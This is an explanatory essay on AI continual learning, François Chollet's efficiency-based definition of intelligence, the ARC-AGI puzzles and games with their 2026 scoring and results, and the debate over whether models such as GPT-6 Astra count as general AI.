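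Patel sets out this case in *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job* before arguing against it. New employees often need six months to become useful, and a long enough context could hold a record of all six months' work. If a job involves reading and writing 30,000 tokens a day, 125 working days come to 3.75 million tokens, about four times what leading models could accept in August 2026. Context lengths have grown 30-fold a year, according to Epoch AI's *the huge potential implications of long context inference*, so even much slower growth would soon close that gap. But such a long context could still be expensive to run, and the model might not use it well.

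Patel has two main objections. The first is that storing an ever longer record is different from learning. People forget most details and keep a compressed version, which Patel thinks helps them apply what they have learned to new situations. A model that rereads a record of a thousand sales calls has the facts, but may never form a good salesperson's general sense of customers. The second is that most of what happens in deployment is wasted. Deployed models work in real organisations and make real mistakes, which is the experience that training lacks, but little of it changes their weights.

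The second objection is about efficiency, and developers could partly address it by training the next version on records of past work. The first objection is central to the dispute, but there is little evidence on it. Agents often carry over facts and working code successfully, but are much less reliable at judging when an old lesson applies. That fits Patel's view, but it does not show that changing the weights would work better, because Asawa and colleagues, Epoch AI, and Qin and colleagues all tested systems with frozen weights. A wrong lesson could also be harder to correct in a model's weights than in its notes.

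The progress on the board game between July and October also shows that frozen models can get better at learning from notes. A developer can train this skill beforehand, as pretraining produced in-context learning. External memory may then be enough for jobs whose important lessons can be recorded as words, files and examples. Skills that are hard to write down, such as recognising a promising research idea, are a harder test.

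Some designs fall between the two positions. Van de Ven, Wang and colleagues (2026) propose combining changes to the weights with in-context learning through a memory made of separate modules. In test-time training, a model keeps adjusting some of its weights while it reads, so it compresses a long text instead of keeping every token available. Researchers writing for NVIDIA report that, in models with 3 billion weights, one such method kept improving as the text grew longer, without the usual slowdown. To count as continual learning, the changes would also have to last beyond the text that produced them, and the model would again have to avoid overwriting what it had already learned.

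## Measuring how efficiently a system learns something new: the ARC-AGI tests

The experiments on transfer and memory mostly compared a system with and without earlier training. Another way to judge learning is by how much experience a system needs to pick up an unfamiliar skill, and whether a person would need less. The AI researcher François Chollet based a definition of intelligence on this comparison in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) and published a set of puzzles to go with it. ARC Prize, which Chollet later co-founded, has developed the puzzles into three generations of tests called ARC-AGI. The best score on the newest generation rose from 0.5% in March 2026 to 100% in November.

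### Why skill is a poor measure of intelligence

Chollet argues that developers who know the task in advance can give a system almost any level of skill at it. They can build in knowledge of the task, as Deep Blue's engineers did with chess, or supply enormous amounts of training data. The skill then reflects the developers' effort, and the system may lose it if the rules change a little.

Chollet therefore defines intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires skills over some range of tasks, taking three things into account:

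- **Priors** are the part of the solution that the system already had before it started on the task.
- **Experience** is the relevant new information it receives while learning.
- **Generalization difficulty** is how much its behaviour has to change between practice and the test.

In simplified form, the formula is

intelligence = average over tasks of [skill × generalization difficulty / (priors + experience)]

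with more weight for tasks that people value more. *On the link between conscious function and general intelligence in humans* (2022) paraphrases it as the speed of acquiring skills divided by the experience, knowledge and built-in structure needed. "Speed" has to mean progress per unit of information here, since the formula doesn't count hours.

Chollet measures priors, experience and difficulty with Kolmogorov complexity, the same K that Legg and Hutter used. For generalization difficulty,

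difficulty = K(test solution, given the practice solution) / K(test solution)

The practice solution is the shortest program that performs perfectly in practice, and the test solution is the shortest one that performs well enough in the test. Suppose a program for driving in any weather takes 1,000 bits, and someone who already has the practice solution for dry roads needs another 300 bits to produce it. For a learner who practises on dry roads and is tested in all weathers, the difficulty is 300 divided by 1,000, or 0.3. If the test also uses only dry roads, the difficulty is zero, and the task adds nothing to the learner's intelligence score however well it drives.

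Suppose two learners both pass the all-weather test with a skill of 1. One had priors of 0.1 and experience of 0.5, so it scores 0.3 / 0.6 = 0.5. The other had priors of 0.4 and experience of 2.6, so it scores 0.3 / 3 = 0.1. Both drive equally well, but the first counts as five times as intelligent on this task because it needed less in priors and experience.

Nobody can calculate Chollet's formula for a real system, and the same is true of Legg and Hutter's measure. Unlike Legg and Hutter, Chollet counts only tasks that matter to people, and he thinks human intelligence is itself specialised. For example, people are very good at finding a short route through a handful of points on a map, but when asked for the longest route, they do worse than the simple rule of always going to the farthest remaining point. Chollet concludes that generality comes in degrees, within a chosen range of tasks,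 and that a test should use people as its standard.

A fair comparison also requires that people and machines start with similar knowledge. Chollet takes his list of this knowledge from Core Knowledge, a theory in developmental psychology about what children are born knowing or learn very early. The list covers objects, which persist and move as wholes; agents, which pursue goals; small numbers; and simple geometry, such as the difference between inside and outside. Chollet admits that psychologists have not settled exactly what belongs on it.

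### Puzzles with a new rule each time

Each puzzle in ARC-AGI-1, the 2019 test, shows usually about three pairs of coloured grids. A hidden rule turns the first grid of each pair into the second. The solver has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid, with two attempts at the answer. Cognizant's *Small AI Model Reaches 76% on ARC-AGI 1* (2026) gives the example of a rule that moves objects as if gravity were pulling them. The first grid might show scattered blocks, and the second the same blocks resting on the bottom edge. The solver then gets a grid with different blocks and draws where they land. The next puzzle uses a different rule, so remembering this one doesn't help.

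*ARC Prize 2025* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2026) reports that two people who tried the private puzzles scored 97% and 98%. Language models did very badly on them for years. In a statement that Willison (2024) reproduced, Chollet gave the record as 0% for GPT-3 in 2020 and 5% for GPT-4o in 2024. In December 2024, OpenAI's o3, which reasons at length before answering, scored 75.7% within the test's $10,000 computing limit and 87.5% with 172 times as much computation. Chollet called this a surprising and important jump, and wrote that all intuitions about AI would need updating.

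ARC-AGI-2 followed in March 2025. It has the same format, but its puzzles combine several rules and take people about 300 seconds on average instead of 30. The best entry in that year's competition solved 24%. By July 2026, GPT-5.6 scored 92.5%, according to ARC Prize's *Results*.

A high score on these puzzles need not mean general intelligence, partly because they are all of one type. *Understanding and Benchmarking Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a response to o3's result, objects that every puzzle asks for the simplest rule that fits the examples and has a single correct answer. Cognizant's experiment supports this. Its researchers trained a small model, with 75 million weights, from scratch on ARC data alone. Training and testing took a little over four hours on one chip, and the model solved about 76% of ARC-AGI-1's public evaluation puzzles. o3 scored about the same on a different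 set within the computing limit, yet the small model is as narrow as Deep Blue. It solved only about 17% of the harder ARC-AGI-2 puzzles, which did expose some of its narrowness.

Models may also have had a lot of practice on similar puzzles before they are tested. Chollet and colleagues noticed that Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think used ARC's colour code, in which numbers stand for colours, although the prompt mentioned neither the code nor the test. The model's reasoning correctly matched 3 with green and 6 with magenta. They conclude that its training data contained a good deal of ARC material, though they can't tell whether this was deliberate or how much it helped. Keeping the test puzzles secret doesn't prevent such practice if they closely resemble the public ones. A developer can have a model invent similar puzzles, solve them, check the answers and train on the successful reasoning,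 millions of times. In Chollet's terms, this adds a huge amount of experience that the test doesn't account for.

### Games without instructions

ARC-AGI-3 replaces the puzzles with 135 small computer games. The player sees a board of 64 × 64 cells in up to 16 colours and can press a few keys, undo a move or click on a cell. Nobody explains the rules or how to win. The games contain no words, numbers or familiar symbols, and nothing moves until the player acts, so quick reactions don't help. Each game has at least six levels. The first is an easy introduction, and later ones combine what the player should have learned by then.

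In the game cd82, for example, a picture in the top left corner shows the pattern to reproduce. One key rotates a bucket and another dips it in paint. The bucket's direction determines which side gets the paint, so the player must turn it before dipping it. Of the 11 people who tried the game, 8 finished all six levels.

ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* uses 160 recorded games to describe how models from the spring of 2026 failed at this. In the game cd82, Claude Opus 4.7 had identified by its fourth move that one key turned the bucket, and by its sixth that another applied paint, but it never combined the two into a plan and scored zero. GPT-5.5 misidentified the same game as a sand simulation. Both models often treated an unfamiliar game as Tetris, Frogger or another classic, and wasted moves on rules that didn't apply.

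Completing a level could also reinforce a model's mistake about the rules. Opus finished the first level of another game in 37 actions using the incorrect rule that a click teleported its character. The second level required the correct rule, but Opus kept using the incorrect one and never recovered. On the private games that ARC Prize uses for commercial models, GPT-5.5 scored 0.43% and Opus 4.7 scored 0.18%.

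ARC Prize's technical report, *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), describes how the test's designers tried to limit the benefits of practice. Only 25 games are public. The other 110 are private, harder, and deliberately different from the public ones. Half of the private games are for testing commercial models, which run on their companies' own computers, so there is a small risk that these games will leak. The other half are for a competition whose entries run offline.

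### Counting actions

ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* reports that the organisation tested 458 members of the public at a test centre in San Francisco. They saw each game once, had one attempt at it and got the same information as the models. The designers kept a game only if at least two people finished it.

People collectively can solve 100% of the games, as ARC Prize says, but a typical person solves far fewer. On the 25 public games, which are easier than the rest, participants finished the game in 145 of 342 attempts, or 42%. A model that finishes every game therefore does far better than the average participant.

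A full score depends on finishing each level and on how the number of actions taken compares with a human baseline. Only moves that affect the game count as actions, so thinking does not count. The baseline is the median number of actions among the people who completed the level, or the higher of the two middle numbers if an even number of people completed it. At the March launch, the baseline was the second-best result among ten players, according to The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans*. ARC Prize relaxed it in April because one player's lucky early choice could set a baseline that was very hard to match.

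ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Scoring Methodology* gives the rule for each completed level:

level score = (human baseline / AI's actions)², up to a maximum of 1.15

Squaring punishes waste. An AI that needs twice as many actions as the baseline gets 25% for the level, and one that needs ten times as many would get 1%. In practice, the testers stop a commercial model after five times the baseline, to save money. Later levels count for more, with level 1 having a weight of 1, level 2 a weight of 2, and so on. Here is a made-up game with five levels:

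| Level | Human baseline | AI's actions | Level score | Weight × score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 10 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 10 | 20 | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| 3 | 20 | 16 | 1.15 (reduced from 1.56) | 3.45 |
| 4 | 20 | 80 | 0.0625 | 0.25 |
| 5 | 30 | not completed | 0 | 0 |

The last column adds up to 5.20 and the weights add up to 15, so the game score is 5.20 / 15, or 34.7%. A further limit stops an AI from making up for unfinished levels by playing the others very efficiently. With four of the five levels completed, the score can't exceed (1 + 2 + 3 + 4) / 15, or 66.7%. The total is the average over all games. (An equation in the technical report applies the 1.15 limit before squaring, which would allow a level score of 1.32, but the report's text and the documentation both give 1.15 as the maximum.)

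This score captures only part of Chollet's formula. The number of actions is a reasonable stand-in for experience within the game. The designers try to hold priors constant by leaving cultural knowledge out of the games, but they do not measure what a model learned before the game began.

### From under 1% to 100%

At launch, Claude Opus 4.6 scored highest among commercial models, at 0.50%. The table gives some later scores, including several for the standard harness from *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026). That harness gives every model the same simple interface and carries forward only the notes the model writes for itself. The alternative, which ARC Prize calls the Provider Adapter, uses each company's own tools to preserve the model's reasoning between moves and condense long records.

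| 2026 | Model | Standard harness | Reasoning preserved |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.5% | – |
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | 38.3% (OpenAI's own run) |
| July | Claude Opus 5 | 30.2% | – |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| October | Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| November | Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | 97.7% |
| November | GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |

ARC Prize began to report both kinds of score after a dispute in July. GPT-5.6 had scored 7.8% in ARC Prize's test. OpenAI reported 38.3% from its own run and objected that the official set-up discarded the model's reasoning after every action. Chollet largely accepted the objection, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*. He ruled out harnesses that were built for the test or contained knowledge of its format, but allowed general settings that any customer can use,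 provided that the settings and their cost are public.

Purpose-built harnesses can raise a model's score without making it better at learning in general. Before the launch, ARC Prize hired researchers to build harnesses using three of the public games and then test them on the rest. One harness raised Opus 4.6's score from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of one game but left it at 0% on another.

A headline that reports a jump in the record from 30% in July to 99.9% in September overstates the change because it mixes the two columns. Within the standard column, the scores of OpenAI's models still rose from 7.8% to 62.7% in under eight weeks.

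### How GPT-6 Astra played

ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports Astra's scores at six settings for how much it reasons before acting. With the standard harness, the scores range from 17.5% to 62.7%. With its reasoning preserved, they range from 96.7%, at the lowest setting ("none"), to 99.9%. Keeping its earlier reasoning evidently helped Astra more than reasoning longer before each move. The 99.9% run also cost less, at about $19,000 compared with about $26,000 for the 62.7% run.

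ARC Prize believes a future AGI should be able to manage with the standard harness. But the people in San Francisco could remember their thinking from the previous move without writing it down, so the higher score is probably the fairer comparison with them. The lower score is a better measure of how well a model chooses what to remember.

With its reasoning preserved and at the highest setting, Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and 51.7% fewer per level on average. This is more impressive than beating the average participant, because the baseline for a late level comes only from people who were good enough to complete it. Once a leading model has understood the rules, it generally plays about as efficiently as a person. ARC Prize had expected models to keep needing much more exploration than people even after they learned to finish the games.

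Astra was efficient in its moves but expensive to run. The 99.9% run works out at about $340 per game, whereas ARC Prize paid its human participants about $13 per attempt, before small bonuses.

In the standard harness, Astra could carry only its own notes from one move to the next, so they must have contained much of what it had learned. In a game with coloured mechanisms that the player can lengthen, shorten and rotate, one plan read "extend8 to3; retract10 to2; shorten8 to1", where 8 and 10 are colours. In another game, a note recorded the turn, the player's coordinates, that it was carrying nothing and that it faced west. Other models had written similar shorthand, but ARC Prize found Astra's unusually precise and compact. In the spring, GPT-5.5 had often described the right rule and then switched to another idea, while Opus 4.7 had committed to wrong ones.

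In a separate trial, Astra could also write and run programs. It wrote a program to find routes through a maze with guards, added rules for combat and then for moving patrols, and used another program to check its predictions against what happened. The human participants had no such tools, so this trial doesn't show how Astra compares with them.

### What a perfect score is evidence for

Astra's result is good evidence that it learned the games while playing them, because the games were private and unlike the public ones, and it used too few moves for blind trial and error. When the best scores were still below 1%, Chollet had already said that any rapid improvement would represent real progress towards AGI, according to Semafor's *AI research foundation releases test that will warn when AGI arrives*.

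It is harder to say how much practice Astra had before the test. A developer could generate thousands of games in the style of ARC-AGI-3 and train a model on them, which the technical report counts as overfitting even if none of the private games leaks. ARC Prize's analysis of Astra gives no evidence that OpenAI did this, but does not rule it out. Preparation can clearly achieve a lot, since the best system built specially for these games in the 2026 competition scored 72.56% on the competition's own private set, without access to any commercial model.

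Some other scores suggest that practice is not the whole explanation. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5.5 scored 72.44% in September, but the smaller Claude Haiku 5.5 scored only 2.82% nine days later, despite solving 89% of the old ARC-AGI-1 puzzles. If practice games were enough, Anthropic could presumably have used them for both models. This is weak evidence, because nobody outside the company knows how it trained either model, and ARC Prize's list of results doesn't state the harness for each score.

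Even if Astra had no special practice, the result would not show that it is more intelligent than a person by Chollet's formula. That would require an estimate of all the relevant knowledge and experience each had before the game. Astra had been trained on a large part of the internet, and the participants had decades of experience with objects, puzzles and perhaps video games. ARC Prize measured how much play each needed after that.

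The games in ARC-AGI-3 are also short and simple, so learning them quickly does not guarantee quick learning elsewhere. ARC Prize points out that their rules are deterministic and their goals fixed, unlike those of the real world. The designers meant people to finish a game within about 20 minutes, and most take only a few. Learning a job takes months, and it is often unclear whether one has succeeded. In Epoch AI's longer and messier board game, practice still helped several leading models only modestly in October.

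ARC Prize calls Astra's result a major milestone but does not claim that Astra is AGI. It had warned at the launch that a perfect score would not prove that a system is AGI. It defines AGI as a system that can acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can, and 135 games cover only a small sample of human skills.

### The December prizes and the next test

The results of the 2026 competition came out on 4 December. Yi-Chia Chen, working with the Austrian research group Fields Model, won the grand prize for ARC-AGI-2 with 91.25%, up from the previous year's 24%. Four teams passed the 85% target. According to the winners' press release, *Österreichische KI-Forschungsinitiative gewinnt internationalen KI ARC Prize*, Chen also came second in the ARC-AGI-3 contest, 1.4 points behind Tufa Labs, which scored 72.56%.

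No one won the $700,000 grand prize for ARC-AGI-3, which requires a score of 100%. GPT-6.2's perfect score did not qualify because entries must be open source and run without an internet connection. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Competition* says the prize carries over to the next contest.

Faisal reports that ARC Prize plans to launch ARC-AGI-4 in the first quarter of 2027, with tasks that require new ideas rather than applications of known ones. The plan fits Chollet's 2024 proposal that AGI will have arrived when nobody can create tasks that are easy for ordinary people but hard for AI. No single test can show that, and designers who fail to find such tasks could simply not have looked hard enough. Requiring new ideas also makes it harder to keep the tasks easy for people. The first three tests worked because untrained people could do the tasks in minutes, but few people produce a new idea on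 request in a 90-minute session.

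## Whether today's systems already count as general AI

ARC Prize published GPT-6 Astra's near-perfect score on 3 September 2026, the day the model was released. Within four days, OpenAI's president and Nvidia's chief executive had both said that AGI was here. Four academics had already made the same claim about earlier models in February and, unlike the two executives, had defined AGI and set out the evidence they thought showed that the models met the definition.

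### What each of them claimed

Eddy Keming Chen, Mikhail Belkin, Leon Bergen and David Danks of the University of California San Diego, whose fields include philosophy, linguistics and data science, published their argument in the journal Nature as *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?* They say general intelligence requires both breadth, meaning abilities in several domains such as mathematics, language, practical reasoning and creative work, and depth, meaning strong performance in those domains. Erika Johnson, writing for the university, reports that they do not require perfection, mastery of every task, a humanlike way of thinking, or abilities beyond those of people.

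Chen and colleagues sort the evidence into three tiers. The first is basic literacy and adequate conversation. The second is expert performance, such as olympiad gold medals, PhD-level problem solving in several fields, and competent creative and practical reasoning. The third is revolutionary scientific discovery, which they do not require for general intelligence because so few people achieve it. They judge that the leading language models have reached the first two tiers. Chen writes that "insofar as individual humans possess general intelligence, current LLMs do too."

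Greg Brockman was much less definite. He told reporters at Astra's launch that he personally thought OpenAI had reached AGI, but left them to decide for themselves. Asked whether this was a formal declaration, he called AGI a "mission concept or spiritual concept", according to a news report that M.G. Siegler quotes. He came closer to giving a criterion in Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*, recorded before the launch. He said that what matters is whether a system can learn from its users and adapt to their needs, either through its weights or through written notes. He did not say how much it has to learn, and he wasn't sure whether Astra, the model before it or the next one would cross most people's threshold.

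Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, wrote on X on 6 September that "AGI has arrived", without defining the term or offering evidence. Roytburg (2026) points out in *AGI is here, Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang has declared* that Huang had described AGI in March as the ability to create a company worth $1 billion. Nobody has shown that Astra can do that. Nvidia also has a financial interest in the claim, though that doesn't make Huang wrong. The company makes the chips on which OpenAI trained Astra, and it invested $30 billion in OpenAI in February, according to The Next Web's *Jensen Huang says AGI has arrived, and 400,000 more GPUs are coming* (2026).

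OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had recently called AGI an "irrelevant marketing term", though he thought many people would look at current models and say AGI had arrived. Rebecca Johnson, an AI evaluation researcher at the University of Sydney, told Information Age that no definition of AGI is stable enough to judge Astra against. OpenAI also defines AGI as systems "generally smarter than humans", and she asked which humans it meant and what the systems would be smarter at.

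### Whether good test results are enough

Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus, in *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, reply that Chen and colleagues mistake good test results for general intelligence. They say that AGI originally meant flexible competence that holds up in unfamiliar situations, and that recent authors have weakened the term. But Gubrud, who used the phrase in 1997, already defined it partly by whether machines could replace people at work.

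They also argue that the same output can come from very different processes. Pigeons can learn to pick out photographs that contain people, including ones they have never seen, but this doesn't show that they reason abstractly. In one study, language models and people rated the reliability of news sources and often agreed. But when the evidence was thin or conflicting, people tended to withhold judgment while the models gave confident answers.

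That is a serious weakness if it persists in newer models. But it shows in the models' answers, so a test with enough doubtful cases would detect it. The study is therefore a better argument for improving the tests than for no longer judging systems by what they do.

Quattrociocchi and colleagues also discount language models' proofs for some problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős, since some of those problems had stayed open mainly because few people had worked on them. This objection no longer applies to the best results. In September, OpenAI announced that an internal model had solved one of the most famous open problems in mathematics, the Navier–Stokes existence and smoothness problem, which concerns the equations for the flow of liquids and gases. A result like that is close to what Chen and colleagues had in mind for their third tier.

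The argument that today's models already count as general AI is weakest where it excuses their failings. Its proponents compare models' false statements to people's false memories. They answer the objection that models have no bodies by pointing out that the physicist Stephen Hawking communicated almost entirely through text and synthesized speech. Each comparison is fair by itself, but hardly anyone has all of these limitations at once. Someone who got facts wrong, could not handle objects and remembered nothing from one day to the next without notes would struggle in most jobs.

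### Astra and the older tests

The AGI Society compared Astra with many tests that researchers have proposed. These tests include Turing's imitation game, in which a machine tries to pass as a person in conversation, and the Lovelace Test, in which a machine has to create something that its designers cannot explain from its design.

The society had direct results for Astra on ARC-AGI-3 and other benchmarks. For the imitation game and the Lovelace Test, it had only evidence from earlier GPT models, which it labelled as such. Judges in a 2025 experiment took GPT-4.5 for the human 73% of the time. Astra would probably do at least as well, but that is an inference, and newer models sometimes do worse than older ones. The testing company Artificial Analysis found that Astra did worse than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, on tests of customer support, scientific programming and reasoning over long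 documents, according to Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era*.

The society also separates Astra's achievements from those of other systems. A model more capable than Astra solved the Navier–Stokes problem, and Astra formalized and verified the proof. Astra also helped improve a result on the gaps between prime numbers, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). Several models together can handle a far wider range of tasks than any one of them, so a claim about Astra needs to be based on Astra's own results.

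Diario TI's *¿Es GPT-6 Astra una AGI?* reports the society's conclusion that the published evidence does not yet show that Astra is AGI. The evidence does not rule it out either, because nobody has published comparable results for some of the abilities on the list.

Two analysts at the consultancy Forrester go further in *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent*. They classify Astra as an early form of competent AGI because it can learn, collaborate and build tools, but concede that it learns only within a session, collaborates unreliably and needs close supervision. Their label resembles the Competent level in *Levels of AGI*, but that level covers most cognitive tasks, a much broader requirement than these three abilities.

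### The Marcus–Brundage bet

In his reply to Huang, Marcus pointed to ten tasks from a bet he had made in late 2024 with Miles Brundage, a policy researcher who had recently left OpenAI. Under the terms in *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?*, Marcus will give $2,000 to charity if AI systems can do at least eight of the tasks by the end of 2027, and Brundage will give $20,000 if they can't. A panel of judges will decide. At those odds, Brundage breaks even on average if AI systems have about a 91% chance of meeting the threshold.

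The tasks include laughing at the right moments in a film, mastering a new video game within hours and writing an Oscar-calibre screenplay. In a September post quoted in the forum thread *On Progress Toward AGI*, Marcus wrote that, as far as he knew, no AI had succeeded at any of the ten. Astra's results on ARC-AGI-3 are relevant to the video game task but don't settle whether AI can do it, because most of the ARC-AGI-3 games take people only a few minutes.

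Forrester's analysts reasonably object that several of the tasks look more like tests of superintelligence than of AGI. Marcus and Brundage drew the list from two essays with criteria for AGI and for intelligence "on par with leading humans". Very few well-educated adults could write an Oscar-calibre screenplay, for example. An AI could match a well-educated adult at everything and still fail three of the tasks, which would be enough for Brundage to lose. Passing eight would be strong evidence of general AI, but passing fewer would be much weaker evidence against it.

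### How broad the abilities are

OpenAI tested Astra on many kinds of work. These are some of the scores it reported in September, two months before Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra came out.

| Benchmark | What the model has to do | Astra's score |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath Tier 4 | solve expert-level mathematics problems | 97.6% |
| OSWorld 2.0 | operate a computer | 72.6% |
| Agents' Last Exam | do realistic professional tasks | 59.3% |
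| Terminal-Bench 4.0 | write software and administer systems by typed commands | 57.9% |
| Humanity's Last Exam, with tools | answer hard questions from many academic fields | 57.2% |
| AutomationBench | complete business workflows across several applications | 41.4% |

No narrow system could attempt all six. Astra is also faster than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. It took about 40 minutes per task on OSWorld, compared with 75 minutes for Sol, which scored 65.7%, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra revives AGI debate as autonomy, cyber skills improve*. Brockman considers computer use the possible start of an "AGI era", according to *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra, its most powerful model yet* (Forlini, 2026). Computer use matters here because a model that can use a screen, keyboard and mouse can in principle do any job that people do with software.

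The scores are nevertheless very uneven. Astra solved nearly all the mathematics problems but failed to complete more than half of the business workflows. It is also hard to judge from such scores whether a system is AGI without knowing how skilled people would do on the same tasks. A score of 59% could be far below a professional's or well above it.

Astra looked less impressive in independent tests than in OpenAI's own. Live Science reports that it scored 61 on Artificial Analysis's general index, the same as its predecessor, and ranked below its predecessor on workplace tasks from 44 occupations. Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy, doctoral researchers at Stanford, were also concerned that OpenAI kept changing its published results. After the launch, the company cut Astra's reported rate of false statements from 4.2% to 2.0%, then changed it back. Reuel and Hardy suspect that companies rerun tests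 under slightly different settings to find the highest score. If so, the published figures reflect a model's best performance, and ordinary users should expect somewhat worse results.

### Jagged AGI

Ethan Mollick, an entrepreneurship professor who writes the newsletter One Useful Thing, tried Claude Fable 5.2 on a range of projects before its release in November. He defined AGI as an AI that matches most human experts at most of the intellectual work people do on a computer, and judged that the model "almost" met that definition. He calls such a system "Jagged AGI" because it still falls well behind people in important parts of many tasks.

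Some of the results were excellent. Mollick asked Fable to turn a tiny keyboard with a few light-up keys into a game console, and he could find no public instructions for doing this. Fable studied the keyboard's two control apps to learn how to light the keys and detect when the knob was turned, then wrote six playable games on the first attempt.

The other projects showed weaknesses that are harder to describe than simple errors:

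- **Teaching literature.** Fable rebuilt a notoriously hard course that the poet W. H. Auden taught in 1941, with material on 35 major works. Mollick found no major factual errors, but the first version was joyless and the second was childish. Fable fixed each problem within minutes once he pointed it out, but noticed none of them itself.
- **Research.** Fable chose a question about what happens when governments change the fee for registering a company, found the data and wrote a paper. It estimated that registrations rose by about 17% when Colorado cut its fee from $50 to $1. Mollick thought the paper was better than he would expect from a second-year doctoral student. But it ran to 182 pages, because Fable answered every criticism with a new analysis and never cut anything. It also failed to preregister the study, meaning to publish its plan in advance, although he had asked for this.
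- **Business.** Asked to earn $20,000 in a year with 20 minutes of Mollick's time a month, Fable screened 22 ideas and designed a service that tells equipment sellers about planned park and water projects. It read public agendas from 201 local governments for the first issues. Mollick compared the plan to good work by a team of MBA students. He stopped before launching it, partly because he worried that it would take customers' money without giving them good value.

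These are one person's impressions of single attempts, and Mollick admits that he could not always tell whether a problem came from a weakness in the model or from a vague instruction. No human has fully checked the research paper. Still, the trials are useful because they cover whole projects, where someone has to decide what is worth doing, what to leave out and when to stop. Benchmark designers mostly make those decisions in advance.

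Mollick's business trial left open whether an AI could run a company for months. In a separate attempt, an AI running a small shop in San Francisco fell behind on the rent, approved staff leave uncritically and lost $62,000 in four months, according to Huxiu's *GPT-6已经这么强，为什么我们还不肯叫它AGI？* (2026). The unpaid rent and careless approvals suggest poor judgement as well as bad luck, though new shops run by people often lose money too.

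Huxiu, a Chinese business and technology site, also reports how much GPT-6's independence depends on the reliability one demands. It can work alone for 12 hours if a 50% success rate is acceptable, but only for 70 minutes if the rate has to be 80%. These figures suggest something about why it fails. If mistakes simply built up at a steady rate, a system that succeeded at 80% of 70-minute tasks would succeed at only about 10% of 12-hour tasks:

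0.8^(720/70) ≈ 0.10

The actual figure is 50%, so length alone doesn't explain the failures. The model probably fails some tasks even when they are short but can do others that take many hours, as one would expect from a jagged system. An employer who can't tell in advance which tasks it will fail still has to check all its work.

### Whether physical ability should count

Mollick's definition leaves out physical work and dealing with other people, and he notes that it therefore excludes most jobs. Many other definitions of AGI also cover only cognitive tasks. Melanie Mitchell objects that cognitive and physical abilities are not easy to separate, because human thinking depends on having a body that perceives the world and acts in it. If she is right, a system without a body may lack some of the understanding that people use even in desk work.

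Chen and colleagues answer that intelligence does not require movement, because Hawking's did not diminish when he lost the ability to move. His example shows that a person can go on thinking with little control over the body, but not that a mind could develop that way, since he had walked, played and handled objects for about two decades before he fell ill.

A better reply to Mitchell is to test whether a system without a body lacks the understanding in question. Astra scored 95.9% on BenchCAD, which requires a model to reconstruct three-dimensional objects by writing design code, so it has evidently learned a good deal about shapes without handling objects. That counts against the strongest form of the objection, though the result may not extend to predicting how a wet plate will slip or how hard to pull on a stuck drawer.

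Much paid work requires a body, even if cognitive ability does not. The AGI Society's list includes the Coffee Test, in which a machine has to make coffee in an unfamiliar home, as well as research on robots and self-driving cars. Those results come from systems other than Astra, so a company that combined Astra with a good robot would have to test the combination.

### The verdict under each definition

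The best current models come closest to AGI under definitions based on what a system can do at a computer with some human help. They are furthest from demonstrating AGI under definitions that require reliable unsupervised work, lasting learning or physical skill.

| Definition of AGI | Verdict for the best current models | Evidence still missing |
|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues: breadth and depth comparable to an individual person's | Yes, in their view since February | An agreed way to weigh failures against successes |
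| Mollick, in One Useful Thing: as good as most experts at most intellectual tasks on a computer | Almost | Good judgement throughout a project, and proof that it can run a business |
| *Levels of AGI*, Competent level: the median skilled adult on most cognitive tasks | Undecided | An agreed list of tasks, with scores for skilled people |
| A well-educated adult's ten mental abilities | Not shown | An up-to-date score (GPT-5 had 57%, with zero for storing memories) |
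| ARC Prize: able to acquire any human skill as efficiently as people do | Not shown, despite near-perfect scores on ARC-AGI-3 | Tests of longer and more open-ended learning |
| OpenAI's charter: outperforms people at most economically valuable work | Not shown | Comparisons with people across most paid work, with little supervision |
| Huang's definition from March: can create a $1 billion company | Not shown | Such a company |
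| Marcus and Brundage: at least eight of ten tasks | Not met by September, as far as Marcus knew | A decision by the judges, due after 2027 |
| Any definition that includes ordinary physical work | No | Robots that can do varied manual jobs in unfamiliar places |

Toby Walsh, an AI researcher at the University of New South Wales, doubts that there will ever be a single test for AGI, because the ability has to be general. He also told Information Age he was very confident that someone would find trivial things that an eight-year-old can do and Astra cannot. He is probably right, but a few such failures would rule out AGI only under definitions that require a system to match people at everything.

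### A proposal for judging the definitions

Aguilera Briones (2026), in *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, proposes DAF-AGI, a framework for judging definitions of AGI before anyone applies them. It rates each definition on five criteria for how well it could settle a public claim that AGI has arrived. A separate audit records who wrote the definition, what they stand to gain, who certifies a result, whether outsiders can verify it and who may change the threshold. The intended users are governments and other bodies that have to act on definitions written by others.

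Aguilera Briones applied the framework to the claim that current systems are AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks. Definitions based on task performance supported the claim, but those based on levels of ability, psychological tests or learning efficiency did not. The economic definition could not settle the question without evidence that AI was replacing labour, and people who reject the term altogether refused to judge the claim.

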